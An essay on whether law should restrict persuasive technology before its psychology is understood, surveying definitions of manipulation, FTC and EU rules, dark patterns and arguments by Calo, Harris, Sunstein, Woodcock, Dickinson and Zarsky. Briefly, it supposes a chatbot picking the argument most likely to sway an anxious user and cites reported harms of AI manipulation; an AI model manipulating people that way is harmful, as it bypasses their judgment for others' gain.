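# Should the Law Limit Persuasive Technology Before Its Psychology Is Understood?

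## What persuasive technology is and what the law already forbids

Persuasive technology is any product or system designed to change what people believe, feel or do. Checkout pages, social media feeds, fitness apps and conversational AI can all be persuasive technology. Governments have long regulated older kinds of persuasion. The open question is whether they should also limit these tools when the makers exploit psychological knowledge about their users.

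Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Alicia Wanless, who researches information operations, asked that question in a 2020 *Foreign Policy* essay, *Should There Be Limits on Persuasive Technologies?* They grant that democracy and the market economy both depend on persuasion, and note that American law already restricts some forms of it: lies about products, hidden sponsors of political advertisements, and undue pressure on people who sign contracts. Psychology, they write, "has been far harder to regulate". As a historical example, they cite Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, who linked cigarettes to women's emancipation by hiring women to smoke in New York's 1929 Easter parade.

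According to Schneier and Wanless, the data available to persuaders has changed since Bernays. A marketer can now build a profile of one person from searches, location, purchases and mood. Software can blend that person's face with a stranger's, so that the model in an advertisement looks like the viewer without the viewer noticing. Schneier and Wanless ask whether that would be acceptable if it sold more than ordinary demographic targeting. They want society to spell out what it permits before the tools improve, but they concede that many of the tools are "more smoke and mirrors than reality" and that nobody yet knows how well they work.

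### Fogg's definition and its problems

The term goes back to B.J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher. At a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction, he and his colleagues named the new field "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". An attempt requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg argued that machines have no intentions either, so a computer is persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or adopt it mean to change someone's attitudes or behaviour.

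Each of those three groups has a different kind of intent. Designers build a video game to teach children healthy habits; a mother gives her son an electronic organiser, hoping he will become tidier; a dieter buys a calorie counter to change his own eating. The dieter's case gives a regulator the least to worry about, because only he chose the goal for himself. In his 2003 textbook, *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg emphasised the designers' intent and defined the term as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors".

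Most of Fogg's early examples were benign, but he also listed a slot machine with animation and narration that make gambling more compelling, and software that seems to require registration and then sends personal data to the company. He noted that in such cases the company gains and the individual loses money, privacy or freedom. His remedy was education and professional ethics. The field then moved into industry. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google. Fogg says that in 2006 he warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, about future persuasive technologies.

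The definition has weak points. Williams (2017), in *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, an Oxford thesis by a former Google employee, found that researchers generally set three conditions: designers must act intentionally, aim to shape behaviour or attitudes, and avoid coercion. But all design is intentional to some degree. A refrigerator's egg rack steers its owner more narrowly than the shelf does, yet it would be odd to call the rack more persuasive for that reason. The definition also leaves out the aims of designers' employers. An app's designers may be tuning it for frequent use because the company hopes to attract investors or a buyer. The condition about coercion adds a moral test to what should be a description.

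For legal purposes, the most useful feature of the definition is that it includes systems designed to change behaviour even if they change nothing or the change is good. Calling a product persuasive therefore does not settle whether it is effective or wrong.

Three everyday products show how broad the category is. One is a checkout screen. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Future of Manipulative Design Regulation* discusses designs such as countdown timers for discounts that do not expire, goods that the site adds to the basket without being asked, and "confirmshaming", or emotional wording that presses people to buy or to keep a subscription. Researchers call such interface tricks dark patterns.

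Another is a personalised feed, where software picks posts or videos for each user based on data about their past behaviour and keeps supplying new ones without a natural stopping point. The last is a chatbot that argues a case and answers the user's objections. It fits a category Fogg described in 1998, the computer as "social actor". People respond socially to machines that speak, show emotion, play a role such as coach or pet, or follow social rules such as taking turns. His example was a cartoon guide on a CD-ROM that praised children for eating vegetables.

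### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

All three products influence people, and so do teachers and friends. Saying which influences deserve suspicion requires more precise terms. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late.

A manager who wants her shop staff to work late in summer can argue that shoppers stay out longer then, so the staff will earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff decide. If she threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses, and the staff cannot afford to lose their jobs, she coerces them by removing every acceptable option but one. They still know what is happening and could explain afterwards why they gave in. If she makes the threat without the authority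 to dismiss anyone, she deceives them, because they act on a false belief.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". This includes most deception, but also much influence that involves no falsehood, because people reason with shortcuts that others can exploit. For example, a seller can frame a true figure so that it looks better, or remind a customer of an irrelevant fact at the right moment.

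Two cases illustrate how manipulation depends on hidden influence. In the first, you love martinis but should not drink, and your friends parade martinis in front of you until you give in. They have not manipulated you, because you saw the temptation for what it was. In the second, friends who know that you worry about your weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober without learning of the plan. They have manipulated you, even though you made the better decision. On this view, manipulation is wrong because it takes part of the decision away from you, even if the result is good.

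Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden when it defeats people's ordinary assumptions about what it is for and roughly how it works. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that something about every influence stays hidden, so a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets might also have to explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues answer that the pictures aren't hidden in their sense, because people can reasonably guess their purpose and roughly how they work. The pictures would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them to move smokers on to drink.

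A further difficulty for the law is that "manipulate", like "deceive", implies success, so nobody has manipulated you unless they actually affected your decision. Proving this would require evidence of how a particular person made a decision, which is often unavailable. Susser and colleagues therefore turn to manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Typically, the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness in judgment and someone has targeted it, though only the first is strictly necessary. A regulator who follows this approach can examine the design of the checkout screen without reconstructing what each shopper was thinking.

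Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He describes a woman who works in online marketing and knows all about targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans for children and recognises the campaign for what it is, but she begins to doubt herself anyway. Klenk thinks the marketers have manipulated her even though she knows what they are doing. He also objects that under the hidden-influence view, influence stops counting as manipulation once the victim sees through it, which shifts attention from the manipulator's conduct to the victim's alertness. He warns that policymakers who accept that view will find it easiest to educate the public and leave the companies alone.

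Klenk's own test looks at why the influencer chose the method. Someone manipulates you when he wants you to do, think or feel something and does not care whether his method reveals to you any reasons you may have for doing so. A meditation app is not manipulative if it sends reminders because they show users why a pause would do them good, but it is if the company sends the same reminders only to raise usage. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced the term "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators are painstaking. He accepts that the test counts a great many ordinary sales as manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. A legislator would therefore still need some other way to sort the harmful cases from the rest.

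The two accounts classify some real products differently. Confirmshaming is entirely visible, so under the hidden-influence view it looks like only crude pressure. Under Klenk's view it is a clear case of manipulation, since the guilt-inducing button gives no one a reason to buy. Ordinary usage is closer to Klenk's view. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as cases that are hard to explain as hidden influence. The entry sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and reports no agreement on which is right. As a working definition that leaves this dispute open, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it, often without the person noticing.

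### The older legal limits

The rules that predate this debate mostly cover deception and coercion, which are the easier cases. In the United States the central one is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2016) restated in a policy on deceptively formatted advertisements that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The trade association ANA (2025) explains in a legal outline for advertisers that the agency does not have to show that anyone lost money to prove deception, but that an unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Under the statute, the injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits do not outweigh.

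Narrower rules supplement this core. Political advertisers must identify themselves in television advertisements. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a contract that one party obtained by abusing a position of power over the other. The European Union has had a general directive against unfair commercial practices since 2005 and has more recently banned manipulation itself.

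These rules are old, but they cover more software design than one might expect. In December 2022 the FTC announced a $245 million settlement with Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, over allegations that its design tricks led players to make accidental or unauthorised purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that many dark patterns are probably illegal already, including adding goods to a basket unasked and selling subscriptions that users cannot cancel. Schneier and Wanless therefore overstated the case when they wrote that there are "few legal or even moral limits on persuasion", since several limits already apply to checkout screens.

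Their blended face is harder to prohibit under existing law. Suppose that the advertisement makes only true claims and clearly names its sponsor. The advertiser has no special power over the viewer, so undue influence does not apply. A lawyer might call the undisclosed blending a misleading omission, but would have to show that it matters to the purchase. A claim of unfairness would require substantial injury, which no one has measured. Much the same is true of a feed that shows a sad person accurate advertisements, or a chatbot that picks, from many true arguments, the one most likely to work on an anxious user. Regulators did once outlaw a technique on thin evidence, during the subliminal advertising scare of the 1970s. As a rule, though, the older law acts on a false statement, a concealed sponsor, an abused relationship or a demonstrable injury, and psychological influence can occur without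 any of these.

### Four things that may be unknown

"We do not understand this technology yet" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

**Whether a technique works.** A countdown timer works if it raises sales compared with the same page without it. Companies' descriptions of their own powers are poor evidence of such effects. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document which, it said, described how the platform could work out when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook replied that the report was misleading and that it did not offer tools to target people by mood. Even if the newspaper was right, the document showed at most that Facebook could detect moods, not that advertisements sold more to teenagers in those moods.

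An experiment that compares sales on pages with and without a countdown timer can show that the timer affects sales, but not how. The timer might frighten people into buying things they do not want, or it might only hurry those who had already decided to buy. The difference matters more under some definitions of manipulation than others. Applying the hidden-influence account requires knowing whether users can tell what is influencing them, while Klenk's test depends on the company's reasons for choosing the timer, which its internal records might reveal.

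Fogg told researchers to study unintended side effects separately from intended impact. A feature can work well and harm few people, or have a small average effect that falls mostly on a vulnerable minority. The Future of Privacy Forum says that children, teenagers, the elderly and people reading in a second language may be more likely to fall for some tricks. It notes that many users enjoy autoplay and endless feeds, while others blame the same features for compulsive use. What counts as harm is also partly a legal choice. If your friends secretly steered you away from martinis and left you no worse off, Susser and colleagues would still say they had wronged you.

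Even a legislator who fully understood how countdown timers affect buyers could not predict from that alone what would happen after a ban. Sellers might drop the timers or replace them with a banner reading "only two left". A wider ban on any design that impairs users' choices could cover too much, because every interface limits choice to some extent by offering a fixed set of buttons. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that such wording could catch trivial or even helpful designs and create compliance work for businesses without benefiting consumers. How often that would happen depends on how regulators enforce the rule and how companies respond, which studies of the psychology of persuasion do not measure.

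## The case for legal limits now

Most people who want legal limits now accept that the science is unsettled. They argue that companies hold the missing evidence and profit while it stays hidden. Companies test techniques on their own customers and keep the ones that make money, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Outsiders cannot see the results, so they struggle to prove harm. If the law waits for that proof, a company does best by keeping its results secret.

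### Profiting from techniques nobody can explain

Before most of the current tools existed, the law professor Ryan Calo described in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) how companies could use technology to exploit people's predictable mistakes. He built on the work of the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that if people make such mistakes, sellers will exploit them. A familiar example is a price of $9.99, which shoppers treat as closer to $9 than to $10. Competition spreads these tricks, because sellers who refuse to use them may lose business to sellers who use them.

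Calo conceded that the old tricks cost each shopper little, but he thought shopping had changed because people now do it through devices that somebody else designed. A website can record what its visitors looked at and what they almost bought. The seller controls everything on the screen and can send an offer at a chosen moment instead of waiting for the customer to walk in.

With enough of these records, a company can find customers' weak points without knowing any psychology. Laboratory researchers start with a hypothesis about a bias and test it on volunteers, and over several decades they have documented a few dozen biases. A company can instead search millions of transactions for moments when customers behaved unusually and to its advantage, note the circumstances, and watch for them to recur. Calo imagines a seller who discovers that people pay more for silver jewellery after a power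 cut. He writes that "the firm will not care" why, as long as the pattern makes money.

The same data can show which customers have which weakness. Calo cites research by Maurits Kaptein and his colleagues on "persuasion profiling", in which software learns what kind of appeal moves a particular person and rewrites the advertisement to match. Someone who likes to follow the crowd reads that a toothpaste is a best seller, while someone who hates to miss out reads that it is available only while supplies last. Companies could also get people to reveal their own weak points. Experimenters have found that people answer a computer's personal questions more readily if it first offers a detail about itself, so a program might say that it tends to be optimistic and ask whether the user is too. The company could use the answer to draw out more information, or sell a list of optimistic users.

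Calo argues that a company can now read each customer as a good salesperson does, reach millions as mass advertising does, and redesign the shop around each person who enters. He does not regard all such personalisation as abuse, since it includes a website enlarging its text for someone with poor eyesight. He would have regulators and courts step in only where the interests of company and customer clearly diverge, as when a florist charges a woman more because it knows she has just had a fight with her spouse. Some cases will be borderline, but courts already decide when influence is "undue" and when a contract term is unconscionable.

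Calo acknowledged that he was partly forecasting. His evidence that companies would behave this way included a patent application for advertising based on behavioural economics and the trade in "sucker lists" of people whom analysts had classed as vulnerable. He also reported that in 2000 Amazon briefly charged regular customers more for the same goods. These examples and the profit motive make the practice plausible, but they don't show how common it is or how much it adds to sales.

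Calo did not ask for a ban either. He thought that doing nothing "could do irreparable harm", but that outright prohibitions of new technology run a high risk of unintended consequences, so he preferred to change companies' incentives. One of his suggestions was an internal review board, loosely modelled on the committees that vet university experiments on human subjects. The board would readily approve research meant to help customers and examine more closely, say, a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund. Another was to require large platforms to offer a paid version, at perhaps ten dollars a month, that takes the user out of the marketing system altogether. He admitted that few people might choose it and that some could not afford it.

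### The asymmetry of power

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has made a similar case to politicians in much stronger language. "Persuasion is about an asymmetry of power," he told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019. Harris performed magic as a child and says it taught him that a magician doesn't need to be cleverer than an astrophysicist to fool him, and only has to know his weaknesses. In his account, a platform's user relies on self-control against a thousand engineers whose software predicts which video will hold that user longest. He cited a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive 70% of the site's traffic.

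Harris concludes that the law has misclassified the relationship between platforms and their users. Platforms present it as a contract between equals, but he thinks it is closer to a client's relationship with a therapist or lawyer, who learns compromising things and could exploit them. Fiduciary law requires such professionals to put the client's interests first. In *Responses to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable John Thune to Tristan Harris*, he accepted that applying this duty to platforms would make their advertising business illegal, just as a doctor may not earn a living by using patients' vulnerabilities to steer them. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), an interview with Robert Wiblin, he later raised the narrower possibility that Congress could forbid large platforms to sell microtargeted behavioural advertising, make them charge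 subscriptions, and subsidise a basic version for people who cannot pay. He also discussed a coming "persuasion apocalypse" in that interview, but his case for fiduciary duties rests on power that he thinks platforms already have.

The comparison with lawyers is imperfect, because a client hires a lawyer to act for her, whereas nobody who opens a free video site has hired it. Harris would say that this is the problem, because the platform knows as much about its users as a therapist would but works for someone else. His claims about harm are less secure. He told senators that high depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170% between 2010 and 2017, and blamed constant visibility to others online. The timing fits, but it cannot show whether social media or something else that changed in those years caused the rise. A fiduciary duty would not depend on that figure, because a lawyer who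 secretly profits from a client's confidences has broken the rules even if the client cannot show a loss.

Harris also says better figures are hard to get because the companies hold the data. Only YouTube knows how often it recommended a given video, he told Kent Bye in *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* (2019), and only Facebook knows how many people clicked on Russian propaganda. He said it is "as if Exxon" produced the pollution but "also owned all the observation satellites" and let nobody else use them. The privacy trade body IAPP likewise noted in its report on the Senate hearing, *US Senate grapples with how to regulate artificial intelligence*, that the algorithms are often proprietary and that neither users nor regulators can inspect them.

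Legal limits can affect whether companies study persuasive technology and publish what they find. Imagine that an online shop tests a countdown timer and finds that most of the extra sales come from people who later regret the purchase. If regulators must prove harm before they can act, the shop may lose its timer by publishing the result, so it has a reason to withhold it and an even stronger reason not to ask about regret at all. If the law restricted such timers until sellers produced evidence about them, the shop would have a reason to run the study and release it.

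Secrecy is a better reason to open platforms' data than to restrict their products. A legislature could order platforms to give independent researchers access and decide about limits afterwards. Harris sees a problem with full publication, since anyone who can read an algorithm can also learn to game it, but giving auditors confidential access would avoid most of that. In the meantime, outsiders can build a mock checkout page and recruit volunteers to test it, but they cannot easily reproduce a feed based on ten years of one person's data. The case for early action is therefore stronger for feeds than for checkout screens.

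### Manipulation as a kind of theft

Cass Sunstein offers a reason to act that depends less on measuring harm. He does not object to influence as such, having co-written *Nudge*, the best-known defence of using psychology to steer people's choices for their own good. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative when it does too little to engage people's ability to think a choice through. Subliminal advertising clearly fits this definition, a deer warning sign clearly does not, and a website redesigned to draw customers to the most expensive products falls somewhere in between.

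In the article, Sunstein mainly tried to define manipulation and explain what is wrong with it, but he also asked why the law so rarely deals with it. He answered that manipulation comes in too many degrees, and that a society committed to free markets and free expression finds it very hard to regulate manipulation as such. He thought the case for a legal response was stronger when the manipulator's motives were more selfish and the technique was better at bypassing deliberation. One of his examples is a credit card company that advertises a very low introductory rate alongside pictures of happy, elegant people with their new purchases.

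Sunstein has since argued for a moral right against manipulation on two grounds. The Kantian ground is that manipulation, like lying, insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. The other concerns only people's welfare. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) argues that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so they lose out when an outsider's choice replaces theirs. This second ground allows exceptions. In the 2015 article, he granted that a smoker who desperately wants to quit may gain a great deal from being manipulated.

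Turning the moral right into a legal one is harder. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) warns that a general legal right could be both vague and too broad, and suggests starting with bans on the most egregious practices. His guiding idea is that some manipulators are thieves, and that the law should forbid theft whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation. In the book's *Epilogue*, he counts hidden influences and "sludge" among the worst cases. Sludge is friction that companies impose, such as making it take far longer to cancel than to sign up.

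The comparison with theft works well when someone pays for a subscription she never wanted, because her bank statement shows the loss and a court can recognize it without a theory of attention. It works less well when a feed worsens her mood or a political message changes her vote. Sunstein's argument therefore supports banning a short list of practices much better than it supports a general law against persuasive technology.

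### A ban on advertising that only persuades

Ramsi Woodcock, a law professor then at the University of Kentucky, argued in *The Obsolescence of Advertising in the Information Age* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2018) that American law should treat most advertising as illegal, even when it is true.

Woodcock starts from advertising's two traditional functions, telling people what was for sale and making them want it. When buyers had few other sources of information, a government that attacked the persuasion would have destroyed useful information too. Today a shopper can learn more from a retailer's product page or online reviews than from any billboard, yet companies have kept spending on advertising. Woodcock infers that informing people was never its main purpose.

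Woodcock bases his legal method on antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, the FTC brought a series of cases against large advertisers. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld its challenge to Procter & Gamble's purchase of the bleach maker Clorox, because Procter's advertising resources would have given Clorox an advantage over rivals. The agency dropped the last of these cases in the early 1980s, after courts and economists came to see advertising mainly as information. Woodcock wants to revive the campaign under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Companies could still provide product information to people who search for it online. Any other advertising would count as illegal monopolisation, and the FTC would not have to prove in each case that the advertiser had monopoly power. Because advertising pays for online search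 and much of the media, he would replace the lost income with subsidies, possibly funded by a tax on firms.

Woodcock is concerned about injury to competition. A company that can win customers with an image has less need to make a better product. To explain how people could buy things they do not really prefer, he draws on the idea from neuroscience that an impulsive system in the brain can override a deliberative one. For example, tourists in London sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way out of habit, not because they prefer to.

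The rival view, which Woodcock associates with the antitrust scholar Robert Bork, is that the image is part of what the customer buys. Woodcock cites an experiment in which people could not tell Coke from Pepsi in a blind test, but preferred a drink labelled "Coke" to an identical one labelled "Pepsi". He takes this as a sign that years of advertising had worked on their minds. Bork could equally have concluded that advertising had made the drink more enjoyable. Woodcock replies that such enjoyment does not make up for buying products people do not really prefer, but whether they really prefer them is the point in dispute. His proposal, the most sweeping one for early regulation, is therefore also the one that depends most on a contested theory of how persuasion works. Calo's and Harris's proposals need no such theory, because they are based on conflicts of interest.

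### Deciding with numbers

All these writers ask governments to act on risks that nobody has fully measured. A simple sum shows when that makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a practice is seriously harmful, *H* the size of the harm if it is, *e* the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule, including any useful products it drives away. The government should act if

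*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that *p* is 0.1, *H* is 100 and *C* is 5, with *H* and *C* in the same unit. A rule that prevents all of the harm has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10, twice its cost, so it passes even though the practice is probably harmless. A rule that prevents only 40% of the harm has an expected benefit of 4, so it fails. With these figures, a rule has to prevent more than half of the harm to pass. The weaker rule would also pass if *p* were 0.13 instead of 0.1, and no one can estimate the dangers of a new persuasive technique that precisely.

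Much of the debate is about which number to change. Calo's account of what companies stand to gain is a reason to raise *p*. Harris thinks *H* is enormous. Woodcock thinks *C* has fallen sharply, because search engines now provide what was useful about advertising. Sunstein thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them no poorer. If he is right, some of the harm is certain.

The calculation so far treats the decision as permanent, but a government that can learn from a rule should account for the option to repeal it. Spread evenly over ten years, the figures are 10 units of harm a year if the practice is harmful and a cost of 0.5 a year for the rule. A government might learn the truth after one year under the rule, and repeal it if the practice turns out to be harmless. The rule would then certainly cost 0.5 in the first year, with a one in ten chance of costing another 4.5 over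 the remaining nine, so its expected cost would fall from 5 to 0.95. The expected benefit of the 40% rule would still be 4, because the government would repeal it only if there was no harm to prevent. The rule that failed under the permanent calculation therefore passes comfortably under this one.

Waiting might still be slightly better if the truth would come out within a year anyway. In its first year the 40% rule prevents 0.4 units of expected harm (0.1 × 0.4 × 10) and costs 0.5, so the government would be 0.1 better off by waiting. But if companies keep the data to themselves, the government may learn nothing from a year without a rule and face the same decision knowing no more than before.

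Irreversible harm also counts against waiting. If damage from the first year lasts, so that it eventually totals 30 units instead of 10, a rule in that year prevents 1.2 units of damage and imposes a burden of 0.5, so the government should act at once. Not all persuasion does lasting damage, since a shopper can return an unwanted kettle, but two years of poor sleep in adolescence cannot be undone. Lost trust is also hard to restore, and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the possible harms of AI manipulation range from the exploitation of individuals to a general erosion of trust.

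Rules can also be hard to reverse. If a ban removes a product from the market, the government may never find out whether it was harmful, and companies that have paid to comply may lobby to keep a rule that burdens new competitors. The benefit of learning is therefore greatest when a rule expires on a set date and requires companies to report data, or when it first applies to only some users, so that researchers can compare them with the rest.

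### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted the precautionary principle of environmental law, agreeing that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions also require whoever introduces a risky product to show that it is safe. Applied to persuasive technology, the Rio version would allow a government to limit a suspect design before settling how it affects the mind, while the stronger versions would require the company to show that the design is safe.

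The standard objection is that regulation carries its own risks, so a principle that forbids every uncertain risk also forbids regulation. Sunstein made this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005), well before he proposed a right against manipulation. For example, a ban on messages timed to moments of weakness would stop a casino from texting a gambler on payday, but it might also stop a health app from texting a smoker at the hour when he usually gives in to a craving.

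Defenders reply that they can reserve the principle for cases where the possible harm is serious and hard to undo, while the restriction does little harm and is easy to lift. Sunstein himself has defended a narrow version for irreversible and catastrophic harms. Countdown timers hardly qualify under the defenders' test, because a refund repairs most of the damage. A two-year limit on endless feeds for children fits better, because companies could switch the feature back on if the fears proved groundless, although they would have lost income and the children would have lost something they enjoyed. Woodcock's ban fails the test because a newspaper that closed after losing its advertising might never reopen, even if the government later decided that the ban had been a mistake.

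## The case for restraint

Opponents of new limits doubt that legislators can identify the harmful forms of manipulation in advance, though few defend manipulation itself. They also think existing law already covers the worst forms. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the broadest version of this case. He would allow any new technology until it demonstrably causes harm, and then have courts deal with the harm under old, general rules such as those on fraud and negligence.

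Dickinson argues that nobody can forecast technology well enough to write good rules for it. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge a central planner would need is scattered among millions of people. Dickinson adds that some of this knowledge does not exist until somebody has to make a choice. He points out that after decades of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, so he sees little hope that legislators will judge generative AI correctly in its first years. If legislators write a mistaken guess into a statute, everyone has to obey it until the legislators repeal it.

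Judges rule on past events after hearing from two sides who each have a reason to bring out the facts. Dickinson cites ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He argues that courts need no new law of machine libel because a company can already be liable for carelessly publishing a falsehood, whether a person or a machine wrote it. He thinks dark patterns such as fake countdown timers need no new law either, because consumer law already treats them as deception.

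Courts can act only if somebody brings a case. Hood could find out what the chatbot had said about him, but a shopper who responds to an advertisement that contains half of her own face doesn't know there is anything to sue over. Harris's complaint about secrecy also weakens the argument from Hayek. Some of what regulators don't know is scattered, but the results of a company's own experiments are all on its servers.

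### Where the law already polices manipulation

In *Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age* (2019), Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, wants legislators to seriously consider rules against commercial manipulation, but he sees several reasons to keep them narrow. Elections, contracts and markets all rest on the assumption that adults make up their own minds. If judges accepted that companies can easily manipulate people, they would struggle to explain why the same people's votes and signatures should count. He therefore expects judges to make only narrow exceptions to this assumption, even when the evidence of manipulation is good.

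The loss to the consumer can also be hard to identify. If a seller manipulates a man into buying running shoes he does not want, the man has wasted his money. But if the seller has changed the man's preferences so that he now wants the shoes and enjoys them, an economist may find no loss. Zarsky answers that people also have preferences about their preferences. The buyer may want the shoes and still wish he were better at saving. Zarsky admits that not everyone accepts this distinction.

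He also doubts that one-off laboratory experiments can show what happens over years, since people may learn to recognise a trick and ignore it. But companies can learn too, and they keep taking customers' money in the meantime. Rival sellers could in principle expose the trick, but Zarsky notes that cautious lenders rarely warn the public about other lenders' teaser rates.

American law restricts some high-pressure selling. It limits how lawyers may approach accident victims for business, the FTC regulates funeral homes' pricing, and customers of door-to-door sellers have time to change their minds. In all three settings the customer is distressed or hurried and cannot easily compare offers. Zarsky cites a related point from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago: people spend time and money protecting themselves from manipulation, which is a waste even when the defence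 works. This waste helps to explain why the law polices some settings and leaves others alone. A shopper can close a high-pressure website in a second, while a widow would have to visit several undertakers in the week of her husband's death to compare prices. Zarsky would extend the existing rules to protect people who cannot realistically leave a dominant platform.

### Past alarms about new media

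In 1899 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion" that would leave millions unable to concentrate. Dickinson compares this with earlier fears that novels would corrupt women, and with the campaign against comic books in the 1950s. At a Senate hearing in 1954, a psychiatrist testified that comics had influenced every delinquent or disturbed child in one study. This testimony proves little, because millions of well-behaved children were reading the same comics. Under threat of regulation, publishers nevertheless adopted a code that restricted their work for decades.

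Persuasive technology has had its own false alarm. In the 1970s, many Americans feared that advertisers were hiding images of sex and death in the ice cubes in liquor advertisements. Schneier and Wanless call the scare "pretty much all a hoax", but two federal agencies declared the technique illegal.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen called such episodes moral panics, and the US Supreme Court cited their history when it struck down a California law on violent video games. A legislator who hears that a new feed or chatbot is ruining young minds should therefore start with a fairly low estimate of the danger.

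But Dickinson mostly chose alarms that look foolish today. Wiblin and Harris recall Socrates's fear that writing would ruin people's memories, then point to two worries that proved justified. Historians think the printing press probably brought on religious wars, and radio helped Hitler and Stalin stay in power. One of Dickinson's examples, the elevator, also partly supports restraint. Before Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in 1854, frayed ropes were a common cause of accidents, so people had good reason to take the stairs. Legislators later passed some silly rules, such as New York's ban on women operating elevators before seven in the morning, but they also required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson does not try to count both the foolish alarms and the justified ones, such as the warnings about cigarettes, which someone would have to do to learn how often alarms are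 right.

### Abuse by governments

The first commenter on the essay at Schneier on Security wrote that there is "a fine line between preventing manipulation and suppressing dissent". A minister who dislikes a protest movement could call its frightening videos psychological manipulation and find an expert to agree. Wiblin and Harris note that politicians also have a motive to reshape communication technology to help their own side.

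Dickinson argues that officials use broad laws selectively because no agency can pursue every offence. His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with hackers in mind. In 1996 Congress extended it to nearly every computer with an internet connection. Prosecutors could then argue that an employee who broke office rules on computer use had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who searched a licence plate database for private reasons. Dickinson's evidence of political targeting is weaker, because he cites both allegations that the tax authority singled out conservative groups under President Obama and later reporting that it had scrutinised groups on both sides.

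Another reader replied that people can commit murder with a screwdriver, and that governments sensibly punish the murder and leave screwdrivers legal. Legislators can also reduce the danger by drafting narrowly. An official could do far more harm to dissidents with the power to punish anything that "distorts judgment" than with a ban on fake countdown timers. Dickinson prefers broad standards to specific rules when technology is changing quickly, but broad standards leave officials the most discretion. He trusts judges to apply them more fairly than agencies would, yet the hacking law went uncorrected for 25 years after Congress widened it.

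Leaving platforms alone also has political risks. Harris compares Facebook to an unregulated voting machine and suggests that it could quietly favour politicians whose policies suit it.

### Advocates use the same techniques

Almost all communication is an attempt to influence someone, and Zarsky counts his own article as an example. A law against exploiting emotion would apply to charities that print a photograph of one hungry child on the envelope, health departments that frighten smokers, and campaigners who tell supporters that tonight is their last chance to give.

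Zarsky replies that the new commercial persuasion tailors the message to each person, adjusts it in response to feedback, often works without the person's knowledge, and uses software to discover which appeals succeed. A legislature could limit its restrictions to systems with all four features. But many political campaigns would still be covered, because they test messages on supporters and tailor what they send. The reply works better in commerce, to which Zarsky limits his argument, because legislators can act on the conflict of interest between seller and customer without deciding which causes deserve protection.

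### Compliance costs and large companies

Dickinson expects new rules to benefit the largest technology companies. Each has far more at stake in the wording than any single voter, and it employs the people who understand the technology. In 2018 Californian legislators rushed through a privacy law to head off a ballot initiative funded by a property developer. According to Dickinson, they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the law. In its own assessment, the state predicted that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs. When Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Some of the harm is invisible, because nobody can count the apps that developers never built for lack of advertising revenue.

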